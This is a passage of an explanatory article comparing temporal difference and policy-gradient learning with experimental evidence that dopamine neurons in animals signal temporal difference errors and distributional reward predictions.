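# What temporal difference learning in the brain does and does not tell us about reinforcement-trained AI

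## What are temporal difference learning and policy-gradient learning?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, without being given the right answers. Two families of reinforcement learning algorithms matter for comparing brains with present-day AI. Temporal difference (TD) learning improves predictions of future reward by using each prediction to correct the one before it. Since 1997, many neuroscientists have interpreted the firing of dopamine neurons as the error signal in TD learning. Policy-gradient learning improves behaviour directly by making actions more likely when they turn out well, and AI developers use it to train language models on reward. The two families are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary and some arithmetic.

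### States, rewards and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, reduces the learning problem to three signals that pass between a learner and its surroundings. The state is the situation in which the learner has to choose, such as the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard. The action is the choice. The reward is a single number that the learner receives afterwards and is trained to obtain more of. In chess, the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding captures, because a program might then find ways to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. They also treat the computation of reward as outside the learner, even when it happens inside an animal's body, because it defines the task and the learner cannot change it at will.

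The return is the total reward from a given moment until the end of the episode, which might be one game or one trip through a maze. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, but the same reward three steps from now adds only 0.81 to the return. If γ is 1, there is no discount, and if γ is 0, only the reward on the next step counts.

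A policy is the learner's rule for picking actions, which gives a probability for each possible action in each state. The value of a state is the return to expect from that state onwards under a given policy, so a winning chess position has a lower value for a player who blunders. Value also differs from reward, since nearly every position in a chess game carries a reward of 0, even though some of those positions are almost won and others almost lost.

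### From Rescorla and Wagner to temporal differences

TD learning grew out of the study of animals. Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at the sound of a metronome that regularly preceded food. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin showed in rats that this kind of learning depends on more than closeness in time, though psychologists could suppose for decades that closeness was enough. The effect he demonstrated is called blocking, and Sutton and Barto describe a version with rabbits. The experimenter sounds a tone before each puff of air to the eye until the rabbit closes its inner eyelid at the tone alone. The experimenter then presents a light with the tone, followed by the same puff. When the light later appears by itself, the rabbit hardly responds, although rabbits that skipped the first stage readily learn about the light. The light came equally close to the puff in both groups, so closeness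 in time cannot explain the difference.

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only when events violate their expectations. Their rule, with its two rate factors merged into one learning rate α, runs:

change in V(cue) = α × (R − V(total))

Here V(cue) is how strongly one cue predicts the outcome, V(total) is the sum of the strengths of all cues present, and R is the strength that the outcome can support. Once the tone fully predicts the puff, R − V(total) is zero, so the light gains no strength.

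The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event, with no representation of time within it. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count this among the rule's main limitations. Another of Pavlov's experiments shows the problem. His assistant took a dog trained to salivate at a metronome and showed it a black square just before the metronome, without giving food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. Under the rule, it should not have learned to do so, because no food followed.

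In the 1980s Sutton and Barto extended the rule so that it runs from moment to moment. At each step the learner computes a TD error, δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

It then adds αδ to the value of the state it has just left. The first two terms of δ, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, are a new estimate of the old state's value. This estimate is usually better than the old one because it takes into account what happened in the latest step. This explains how the black square gains value. There is no reward when the metronome starts, so r is 0, but the metronome already has a positive value, and the update adds some of that value to the square.

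The TD model also predicted, before anyone had observed it, that blocking should fail if the added cue begins *earlier* than the trained one, and that the trained cue should lose strength as the added cue gains it. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham tested this on rabbits in 1987 and found both effects. Their result is better evidence for the model than blocking itself, which the earlier model it extends was built to fit. Sutton and Barto still call the TD model far from perfect as an account of conditioning.

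### A worked example

Suppose an animal sees a cue, waits through a delay, and then gets a reward of 1. Future rewards are not discounted, the learning rate is 0.5, and all values start at 0. The cue comes at unpredictable moments, so the time before it keeps a value of 0.

On trial 1, the error is zero until the reward arrives. The reward produces an error of δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the delay state rises by half of that, to 0.5. On trial 2, moving from cue to delay produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the value of the cue state to 0.25. The reward now produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the value of the delay state to 0.75. On trial 3, the values of the cue and delay states reach 0.5 and 0.875.

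| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the delay begins | Error when the reward arrives | Cue value afterwards | Delay value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The three errors on each row add up to 1. Nothing predicts the cue, so every trial brings a total of 1 more than the animal had reason to expect. Learning changes only the timing of that surprise, which moves from the reward to the cue. If the experimenter withholds the reward after long training, the error when the reward was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

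### Bootstrapping and waiting for the outcome

Correcting a prediction with a later prediction is called bootstrapping. The alternative, called a Monte Carlo method, is to wait until the episode ends and then move the value of each state visited towards the return that followed it. In the example above, waiting looks better because it would have raised both states to 0.5 on trial 1 and to 0.75 on trial 2, while TD learning carried information about the outcome back by one state per trial.

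Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, uses a board game to show why it can help to update one prediction from another instead of waiting for the outcome. A player knows from experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. The player then reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and happens to win. A method that learns only from final outcomes rates the new position as winning, because the only game that passed through it was won. A TD method rates it as bad, because it led straight to a position that usually loses. Given what the player knows, the TD rating is sounder, since the win came from luck later in the game. But if the bad position loses except when the player reaches it from the new one, the TD rating is wrong, because it relies on a value averaged over all the ways of reaching the bad position.

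Sutton also simulated a marker that starts in the middle of a row of five states and steps left or right at random until it falls off one end. The learner has to predict, from each state, the chance that the marker will leave on the right. He built 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner went over each set repeatedly until its predictions settled, pure one-step TD learning came closest to the true chances, and the method that waits for outcomes did worst. The waiting method fits the walks it has seen as closely as possible, including their random variation, so it predicts new walks less well. When the learner saw each set only once, a blend of the two methods did best, partly because one-step TD is so slow to pass information back to earlier states, but one-step TD still did better than waiting.

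Sutton and Barto report in their 2018 textbook that TD methods usually learn faster in practice than Monte Carlo methods on tasks that involve chance, although nobody had proved a general speed advantage by then. TD methods can also learn before the final outcome is known. For example, a driver expects a 30-minute trip home but after 25 minutes is stuck in a jam, with perhaps 25 more to go. TD learning can correct the first estimate immediately, while Monte Carlo learning can't correct it until the trip is over.

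### Learning the policy directly

A learner with good predictions of this kind can act by choosing the action with the highest estimated value, as many successful systems do. Policy-gradient methods instead directly adjust the parameters θ of a policy (in a neural network, the strengths of its connections) to increase the expected return.

The classic version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The learner plays out an episode, and then for each action a that it took in a state s it makes the update:

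θ ← θ + α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a|s)

The last factor is the gradient of the log-probability of the action. Moving the parameters in this direction makes that action more likely in that state. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient of the action's probability by the probability itself, which keeps frequent actions from being favored merely because they are reinforced more often. G is the return that followed the action. If the only reward comes at the end, G is that reward. The baseline b is the return the learner expected. The difference G − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action did than the baseline.

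For example, a policy might choose between two buttons, at first with probability 0.5 each. Its parameters are one score per button, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The learner presses the left button and gets a reward of 1 where the baseline was 0.4, so the advantage is 0.6. For the softmax, the gradient is 0.5 for the left score and −0.5 for the right. With a learning rate of 0.5, the left score rises by 0.15, the right score falls by 0.15, and the probability of pressing left rises to about 0.57. If the reward had been 0.2, the advantage would have been −0.2 and the probability would have dropped to about 0.475. A positive reward can thus make an action *less* likely. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) explains that an action that returns less than its state normally yields was a poor choice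 in that state.

The baseline does not change the average direction of learning. The actions' probabilities always add up to 1, so anything the baseline adds to the push on one action is offset, on average, by what it takes from the others. According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a baseline often reduces the variance of the updates. In the textbook's test problem, REINFORCE learned much faster with a baseline than without one.

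That test problem also shows that learning a policy directly can give results that are hard to match with action values. The learner walks a short corridor whose three squares all look the same to it, and in the middle square the "left" and "right" moves have swapped effects. Each step gives a reward of −1. A method that picks the higher-valued action, with a 10% rate of random exploration, gets an average total reward below −44 even if it settles on the better direction. The best policy goes right about 59% of the time and averages −11.6. REINFORCE can find such a mixture because it adjusts the action probabilities directly.

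REINFORCE's weakness is that its gradient estimates are noisy, because it uses the complete return. In a chess game with a reward only at the end, every move of a won game gets the same credit, including blunders, apart from whatever the baseline subtracts. It takes many games to tell the good moves from the bad. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) also points out that basic policy-gradient methods estimate their gradient from experience collected by the current policy, so they need more data than methods that reuse old experience.

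### Actor-critic methods

Actor-critic methods combine the two families. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned predictor of value used to evaluate the actor's choices during training. In the simplest form, r + γV(next) replaces the full return in the REINFORCE update, and the critic's value for the current state serves as the baseline. The gradient is then multiplied by r + γV(next) − V(current), which is the TD error. The same error is used to correct the critic's prediction and to update the actor according to whether its last action went better than expected. Learning no longer has to wait for the end of the episode. Sutton and Barto compare the critic's signal to conditioned reinforcement in animals, the kind that makes people work for money, which is valuable only for what it leads to. Using the critic's estimates introduces bias, because their errors carry over into the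 actor's updates. Plain REINFORCE is slower, but its updates point in the right direction on average.

Definitions of "critic" vary. Sutton and Barto reserve the word for a value estimate that bootstraps, which excludes the learned baseline in REINFORCE. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* uses it more loosely, for a value network fitted to sampled returns. The looser usage hides a difference that matters for comparisons with the brain. REINFORCE with a learned value baseline subtracts the expected return from the actual return, which gives a reward prediction error in the ordinary sense. This is a TD error only if the calculation also includes a later prediction, or if the episode lasts a single step, in which case there is no later prediction and the two errors are equal.

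The dopamine neurons in this comparison lie in the midbrain and connect mainly to the striatum, which is involved in valuing things and selecting actions. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, activity that resembles a reward prediction error is most evident in the neurons that run from one midbrain region, the ventral tegmental area, to the lower part of the striatum, above all to the nucleus accumbens.

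## What is the evidence that dopamine neurons signal a temporal difference error?

Starting in the 1980s, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys that were working for food and juice. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that the neurons' firing matched the error term of TD learning. Later recordings quantified the match, and experiments that switch dopamine neurons on and off showed that their activity can cause learning. Fewer experiments, most of them newer, test whether the signal is specifically a TD error, since a simpler prediction error, or value itself, could explain much of the same data.

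### Three responses in monkeys

In one task, a monkey earned a drop of juice by touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The neurons now fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing had happened in between to mark the time, so the brain must have kept track of when to expect the juice. The TD errors in the worked example above form the same pattern after long training.

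Schultz and colleagues wrote in 1997 that 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons responded to rewarding stimuli. Dudhabhate and Costa apply this figure to the whole three-part pattern, but the 1997 paper gives it before discussing the shift and the dip. The 1997 paper's famous illustration of all three responses comes from one neuron. Whichever way the figure is read, many dopamine neurons did not fit the pattern.

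To simulate the task, Schultz and colleagues had to decide what counts as a state during the wait for juice. They assumed that a cue sets off a chain of internal markers, one for each time step since the cue began, each with its own adjustable weight. With cues at steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60, the simulated error moved over many trials from the reward to the first cue. The model also predicted that after an animal had learned a sequence of two lights followed by a reward, omitting the second light would cause a dip when that light was due. Schultz and colleagues used the markers for convenience and acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how brains represent a stimulus over such intervals.

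Experimental results soon conflicted with the assumption. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, shifted the time of the reward. When juice came half a second early or late, the burst at the juice returned. Late juice also produced a dip at the usual time, as TD learning predicts. The simple model predicts the same dip after early juice, because its markers run on after the juice, but no dip occurred. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, describe a possible explanation in which the animal infers from the early juice that the trial is over, so it no longer expects juice at the usual time. This is plausible, and other experiments support the idea that dopamine neurons use inferred states. But it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a mismatch between the model and the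 data could mean that the learning rule is wrong or only that the model uses the wrong list of states.

Of these responses, the burst at the light points most clearly to TD learning. A rule that subtracts expected from actual reward at the expected time can explain the lack of response to predicted juice and the dip when juice is missing. It can't explain a burst at the light, when no reward has arrived. In TD learning, this burst comes from the jump in value when the light appears. But a neuron that signalled value itself would also fire more at the light.

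### Measuring the error trial by trial

Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, asked which calculation on past rewards best predicts the firing of a dopamine neuron. Two monkeys chose when to move their eyes to a target during each four-second trial. They earned water if they moved within a hidden time window, from 0.2 ml near the start of the window to 0.28 ml near the end. The window shifted without warning about every hundred trials, so the monkeys kept getting rewards larger or smaller than their recent ones.

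The two researchers recorded 81 neurons and analysed the 50 with at least 100 trials. For each neuron, they used regression to predict firing just after the outcome from a weighted sum of the current reward and the ten before it. If the neuron signals an error, the current reward should have a positive weight, and past rewards should have negative weights that are closer to zero the older the reward. The fitted weights showed this pattern, which the regression did not assume. Reward history significantly affected 44 of the 50 neurons, though on average it explained only 29% of the variation in a neuron's firing. The best-fitting learning rate was 0.7. At that rate, the latest reward makes up 70% of the expectation, the one before it 21%, and the one before that about 6%.

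The match between firing rate and prediction error held only for outcomes that were better than expected or slightly worse. When outcomes were worse than that, the neurons were silent in the period after the outcome, no matter how much worse it was. They normally fire only about five times a second, which leaves little room for a decrease. Bayer and Glimcher suggested that a separate system, possibly one that uses serotonin, might carry negative errors. They also pointed out that nearly all the bad outcomes in their data were trials with no water at all, and that the timing of individual spikes could carry information that is lost in an average rate.

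Two other results fit less well. The neurons fired at the tone that began each trial, but the size of this burst did not depend on recent rewards, whereas a TD error at a cue should grow with the value that the cue predicts. Bayer and Glimcher attribute this to trials following each other so regularly that the tone was not surprising. The size of the error also did not predict how the monkey would change its timing on the next trial. The study gives good correlational evidence for an error that the brain calculates once per trial, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but it did not test whether dopamine neurons compare successive predictions within a trial.

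### Adding and removing bursts

To test whether dopamine bursts cause learning, experimenters used blocking. In blocking, a new cue is presented together with a trained cue that already predicts the reward, and the animal learns nothing about the new cue. Earlier recordings in monkeys had shown that dopamine neurons hardly respond to the reward in this situation. If the animal fails to learn because the burst is missing, an artificial burst should restore learning.

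Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this with optogenetics in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*. The rats' dopamine neurons made a light-sensitive protein that let a laser trigger them. The rats first learned that they could get sugar water from a port while a sound played. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the reward stayed the same. Each time the sugar water arrived during those days, the experimenters stimulated the neurons for one second at 20 pulses per second. One control group received the laser but lacked the protein, and another had the protein but was stimulated between trials.

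A day later, the experimenters presented the flashing light without the sugar water or the laser. On the first presentation, rats that had received stimulation with the reward spent more time in the port than either control group. The effect was short-lived, and over all three presentations the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Steinberg and colleagues also tried to cancel negative errors. They gave trained rats plain water instead of sugar water, or nothing at all, and stimulated the dopamine neurons at the moment when firing would normally dip. Control rats soon responded less to the cue. Stimulated rats kept responding more than the controls, though below their earlier level when they received nothing. Some of the difference between the groups remained the next day without stimulation.

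Stimulation might have worked by making the sugar water more enjoyable, and the error that drove learning could then have arisen elsewhere in the brain. To test this, the experimenters paired stimulation with one of two flavours that rats liked equally, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. This counts against the explanation, although it is a null result on a single measure of preference.

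The blocking experiment shows that a dopamine burst at the time of reward is sufficient for some learning about an earlier cue. It doesn't show that natural bursts are necessary. It also doesn't distinguish TD learning from the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which predicts the same result because both produce an error at the time of reward. Nor is it clear from the experiment what the rats learned. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in rats in which stimulation led cues to become associated with later events without gaining value themselves.

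In a 2016 experiment reviewed by Starkweather and Uchida, Chang and colleagues tested negative prediction errors by silencing dopamine neurons. Rats learned that each of two cues meant three food pellets, so they should expect six when the cues appear together. If only three arrive, both cues normally lose value, an effect psychologists call overexpectation. Chang and colleagues gave all six, so there was no shortfall, but silenced the dopamine neurons while the rats ate the last three. Afterwards the rats responded less to one of the cues, as if pellets had been missing. The other cue had also been shown alone with its usual three pellets during training, as a reminder. Artificially reducing dopamine neuron firing can therefore weaken a prediction, even though Bayer and Glimcher found that firing rates hardly differ between large and moderate disappointments.

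### Manipulating dopamine and the cue response

These experiments changed dopamine at the outcome. TD learning also predicts that the dopamine burst at the cue develops because of errors later in the trial. *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* tested this directly. Two cues predicted the same liquid reward, but with one of them the experimenters also stimulated dopamine neurons when the reward came. The neurons came to respond more strongly to the cue that predicted stimulation, and the monkeys came to prefer it. The recordings come from only eight neurons in one monkey, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain the stronger response, because it has no error at the cue. The monkeys' preference is somewhat at odds with the result from Steinberg's rats, which showed no preference between flavours, though choosing between cues is a rather different test from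 drinking from two bottles.

Starkweather and Uchida describe another experiment that tested whether the burst at the cue is an error or the prediction itself. Animals first learned that cue A led to a reward. The experimenters then presented A, a new cue B, and the same reward in sequence, using a laser to silence dopamine neurons as A began. If the burst at A is the animal's expectation of reward, silencing it should make the reward surprising again, and the animal should learn about B. If the burst is only an error, the expectation should survive elsewhere in the brain and block learning about B. The results favoured the error interpretation. Starkweather and Uchida caution that the silencing was brief, so a value signal could have recovered before B appeared, and that nobody recorded the neurons to check how the laser affected them.

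### Dopamine ramps

In 2013, researchers reported that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. This looked like a serious problem for the TD account, because after training no step towards an expected reward should be surprising, so the error should stay near zero. Value, however, rises as the reward gets closer. In 2018 the neuroscientist Joshua Berke argued that dopamine conveys motivational value as well as errors, even within fractions of a second. On this view, receptors on the ends of dopamine neurons control release locally, so dopamine can rise in the striatum without any change in midbrain firing.

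TD theorists answer that a ramp can be an error if value rises more and more steeply toward the goal. For example, if five successive positions have values of 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 and 1, with no discounting, the TD errors between them are 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36, which also form a ramp. Dudhabhate and Costa call this a straightforward tweak to the model, but it needs an extra assumption. Ordinary discounting also makes value rise more steeply near the goal, but the γ in the error formula cancels that rise exactly. And with further training, TD learning should remove any remaining errors, as in the worked example. A lasting ramp therefore requires some reason why the animal's values never settle, such as a limit on how precisely its brain represents distance to the goal.

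Since a ramp alone fits both accounts, *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (Kim, Malik and colleagues, 2020) used virtual reality to separate them. Mice travelled along a virtual corridor towards a reward, and on some trials the scene suddenly jumped forward. A value signal should step up at the jump and stay up, because the mouse is now closer to the reward. A TD error should rise briefly and then drop back, because value changes abruptly only once. Kim and colleagues saw the brief rise. They also changed the speed of the scene. A faster scene should increase the TD error, because value changes more quickly, but should not affect the value at each position. Dopamine was higher when the scene moved faster.

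Ramps appeared in the firing of dopamine neurons as well as in dopamine release, so local control of release was not needed to explain them in this task, though it could still play a role in others. These are recordings, so they don't show that the animal learns anything from the ramps. But they are stronger evidence for TD than the original monkey data, because the jumps and changes of speed create cases where value and TD error should behave differently.

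### The gradual shift

In the worked example, the error moves from the reward back through the delay to the cue. For many years, recordings seemed not to show this movement. The response to the reward shrank and the response to the cue grew, with little response during the delay. A learner could produce that pattern without comparing successive predictions.

Amo and colleagues finally observed the movement in 2022, in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses mirrors the progression of temporal difference error in machine learning*. As mice learned over many trials that a cue predicted a reward, their dopamine response moved earlier in the delay between the two. The shift appeared in both the activity of dopamine neurons and dopamine release in the lower part of the striatum.

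The earlier failures to see the shift were weaker evidence against TD learning than they might seem. Methods that blend TD learning with waiting for the outcome, like the one that did well in Sutton's random walks, update several earlier states at once. The response to the cue can therefore grow from the start, with little visible movement between reward and cue. Observing the shift is more informative, because one-step TD learning predicts the intermediate stage and a direct transfer of the response from reward to cue does not.

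### A circuit that takes differences

None of these experiments shows how the brain calculates the error. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the calculation in the connections between the nucleus accumbens and the dopamine neurons that supply it. Their paper, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, reports a series of experiments on 74 mice.

Campbell and colleagues first replaced the reward with a burst of dopamine. Five mice smelled an odour and then, on 75% of trials, received optogenetic stimulation of the dopamine fibres in one part of the accumbens. They matched the strength of the stimulation to the dopamine response to a drop of water, since stronger stimulation might produce learning that natural dopamine does not. Over days of training, the three classic responses appeared: a burst at the odour, a weaker response to expected stimulation and a dip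 when the stimulation was omitted. The burst at the odour and the dip were only about 5% of the size of the response to an unexpected drop of water. They suggest that their small, one-sided stimulation may lack something that a natural reward provides.

Meanwhile, the odour came to excite D1 neurons in the accumbens, which are named after the type of dopamine receptor they carry. These neurons did not respond to the dopamine stimulation itself. Their activity reflected an expected outcome rather than its arrival, as a store of value would.

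In the central experiment, the experimenters stimulated the D1 neurons directly in mice without this training and measured the response of the dopamine neurons. If D1 activity represents value and the circuit calculates a TD error, the TD formula should predict that response. They tested this with seven patterns of stimulation, including steady trains of pulses, a ramp up and a ramp down. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when a steady train started, and their firing dipped when it stopped. A ramp down, which began abruptly at full strength, caused a large burst and then a long period of firing below the normal rate.

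The response during steady stimulation distinguishes a TD error from a plain rate of change. If value stays constant at v and there is no reward, the rate of change is zero, but the TD error is γv − v = −(1 − γ)v, which is negative whenever γ is below 1 and becomes more negative as v grows. During steady stimulation, dopamine did settle below its normal level, and lower when the stimulation was faster.

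A brief increase in D1 activity generally produced a quick rise in dopamine firing followed by a delayed fall. Such a response subtracts the recent past from the present. Campbell and colleagues fitted models that applied this subtraction zero, one or several times. One subtraction was enough, and the model without any did worse. The one-step model predicted 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data not used to fit it. Fixing γ at 1, which turns the TD error into a plain rate of change, made the predictions substantially worse.

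The fits also gave an estimate of γ, about 0.53 per second. A previous study of mice that waited for rewards found 0.56, though another found about 0.9. With a γ of 0.53, discounting is steep, and a reward five seconds away would have only 4% of its full value. Campbell and colleagues suggest that neurons with different discount factors could together produce the more patient choices that animals make over longer delays.

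To test whether the accumbens matters for natural rewards, the experimenters used a drug to silence this part of the accumbens while trained mice received water after an odour. The dopamine response to the odour fell and the response to the expected water rose sharply, while the response to unexpected water stayed the same. This is what should happen if dopamine neurons lose part of the prediction they normally subtract. The result suggests that the normal error signal depends on this region, which is more than evidence of sufficiency could show, though the drug silences more than the D1 neurons.

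Together, these experiments are the most direct evidence for the algorithm itself, because they show that the circuit can compute the required difference before the animal learns the task. It is less clear how much of ordinary learning depends on this ability. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Kauê Costa points out that the odour training changed the mice's facial movements but the study did not show a change in their choices. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed a rival model in which dopamine marks events that may be causally linked, values the study but says it does not entirely rule out his model, because that model also involves a difference between the current and previous states.

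## Do dopamine neurons encode a whole distribution of rewards?

Standard TD learning gives each state a single value, so every dopamine neuron should signal the same error, but recorded neurons differ far more than that. In 2020, researchers at the AI company DeepMind and at Harvard proposed that much of this variety is useful. They suggested that different neurons compare rewards with different predictions, some above the average and some below, which together describe the range of possible rewards and their odds. Machine learning researchers call this distributional reinforcement learning. There is good evidence that dopamine neurons differ in this consistent way, but it is less certain that the brain uses the differences to represent a distribution, because other theories predict much of the same variety.

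### How unequal learning rates spread the predictions out

Suppose a cue pays 2 drops of water or 6, with equal odds. A learner that uses the same learning rate for good and bad surprises ends up predicting the average, 4. Now give it two rates, α⁺ for positive errors and α⁻ for negative ones. Its prediction V stops drifting when the average push upwards equals the average push downwards:

½ × α⁺ × (6 − V) = ½ × α⁻ × (V − 2)

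Let τ be α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻), the share of the total learning rate that goes to good surprises. The equation then gives V = 2 + 4τ.

| Share for good surprises (τ) | Prediction for the 2-or-6 cue | Error when 2 arrives | Error when 6 arrives | Prediction for a cue that always pays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | +3.6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −2 | +2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | −3.6 | +0.4 | 4 |

At τ = 0.9, a reward of 2 produces an error nine times as large as a reward of 6 does, but each unit of that error counts for only a ninth as much, so the two balance. This predictor is called optimistic, and the one at τ = 0.1 is called pessimistic. These terms mean only that a prediction is above or below the average, and no prediction exceeds 6.

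For the cue that always gives a reward of 4, all three predictors settle at 4 because the reward doesn't vary. A learner with all three predictors can therefore tell the two cues apart, which a learner with only the middle one can't do. Statisticians call these balance points expectiles. They generalise the mean in the way that quantiles generalise the median, and a full set of them determines the distribution. If the learner uses only the sign of each error, it learns quantiles instead, and the pessimistic predictor then settles at 2 and the optimistic one at 6.

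When rewards arrive over several steps, an optimistic predictor can't simply bootstrap from its own optimistic prediction for the next state. Suppose the animal gets two independent draws in a row, each paying 2 or 6. The total is 4, 8 or 12, and its expectile at τ = 0.9 is about 10.7. Adding two optimistic predictions of 5.6 gives 11.2, which is too high because a high first draw is often followed by a low one. Distributional TD learning avoids this by computing each error from a prediction sampled across all the next state's predictors. The predictors therefore have to share information, and it isn't obvious how neurons would do that. The main mouse experiments on distributional coding use one cue followed by one reward, so they test the unequal weighting of errors but not this part of the theory.

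### Forty dopamine neurons in mice

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for these predictors in other researchers' recordings from the ventral tegmental area of mice. In one task, the mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 dopamine neurons, Dabney and colleagues estimated a reversal point, the amount of water at which the neuron's response changes from a decrease in firing to an increase. The reversal point should equal the prediction used to calculate that neuron's error.

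If all the neurons used the average, their reversal points would coincide apart from noise. But some neurons reversed between the two smallest rewards and others between the two largest. A reward of 5 microlitres significantly raised the firing of 13 neurons and lowered that of 10. Reversal points estimated from one half of the trials predicted those from the other half (R = 0.58), so the differences were not just measurement noise. Variation between mice did not fully explain them either, since of 16 neurons in one animal, 6 fired more in response to the 5-microlitre reward and 5 fired less.

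In another task, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 dopamine neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic, meaning that their response to the 50% odour was closer to their response to the 90% odour than was typical, and 9 were significantly pessimistic. Chance would produce about three such neurons in total. Most of the neurons were recorded in different sessions, but day-to-day changes in the mice's expectations probably do not explain the differences. A neuron's optimism had no relation to how much the mouse licked in anticipation, and neurons recorded at the same time in one mouse also differed.

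Scattered reversal points alone do not establish the theory. Dabney and colleagues simulated neurons that all shared one prediction but responded to good and bad surprises with different steepness, and their analysis wrongly detected a range of reversal points. However, the simulation could not produce a positive correlation between a neuron's reversal point and how steeply it responded to good surprises relative to bad ones. Distributional TD learning requires this correlation, because a neuron that weights good surprises more heavily should end up with a higher prediction. The real neurons showed the correlation (p = 0.00008), and it also held within the mouse with the most recorded neurons. Dabney and colleagues measured steepness on one half of the trials and reversal points on the other, so noise common to both measurements could not have created the correlation.

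They then treated each neuron's reversal point and relative steepness as an expectile, and used a computer to search for the reward distribution that best fitted all of them. The fitted distribution reproduced several peaks of the true one. In the main analysis they limited the search to the range of rewards in the task, and without that limit the result was similar but more variable. This is impressive for 39 usable neurons, but the researchers did the decoding. The result shows that the firing contains the information, but doesn't show whether any other part of the brain extracts it.

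### Unequal learning in the prefrontal cortex

The mouse analysis also leaves a gap, because it measured how steeply neurons' firing changed with the size of good and bad surprises, whereas the theory is about how much predictions change afterwards. Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, though in macaque cortical neurons.

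In the first task, two monkeys chose between familiar pictures that signalled different chances of reward. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, 41 of 213 neurons signalled prediction errors. The main findings from the mice also held in these neurons. Their reversal points differed consistently and were higher in neurons that responded relatively strongly to good surprises (R = 0.41). Two different pictures signalled each chance of reward, and a neuron's optimism with one set of pictures predicted its optimism with the other, so it is unlikely that the "optimistic" neurons were merely responding to how a particular picture looked.

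In a separate data set, the cues changed in value every five to nine trials, so the monkeys had to keep learning. An optimistic predictor should raise its estimate sharply after a good surprise, so the next good outcome should produce a much smaller error. A pessimistic predictor should adjust more after bad surprises. Muller and colleagues fitted models to 94 neurons and found that separate learning rates for good and bad surprises improved predictions on held-out trials. The imbalance between a neuron's two learning rates was stable across halves of the data (R = 0.62) and correlated with the imbalance in its firing (R of about 0.37).

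This correlation supports the link between unequal firing and unequal learning that the mouse study had to assume. But it is modest and comes from recordings, so it can't show that one causes the other. Muller and colleagues found little evidence of the same pattern in the other regions they examined. Fewer neurons there signalled errors, so the pattern may be absent or too hard to detect.

### Fixed and variable rewards in the striatum

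If dopamine signals drive learning about a whole distribution of rewards, the striatum should store that distribution. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, tested this with cues almost identical to those in the worked example. One pair of odours always led to 4 microlitres of water, another led to 2 or 6 with equal odds, and a third led to nothing. The 2024 preprint by Lowet and colleagues describes recordings from 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice. The mice licked equally for the fixed and variable odours, and their faces, pupils and running did not reliably differ between the two either, so a difference in neural activity was unlikely to reflect a preference or a movement.

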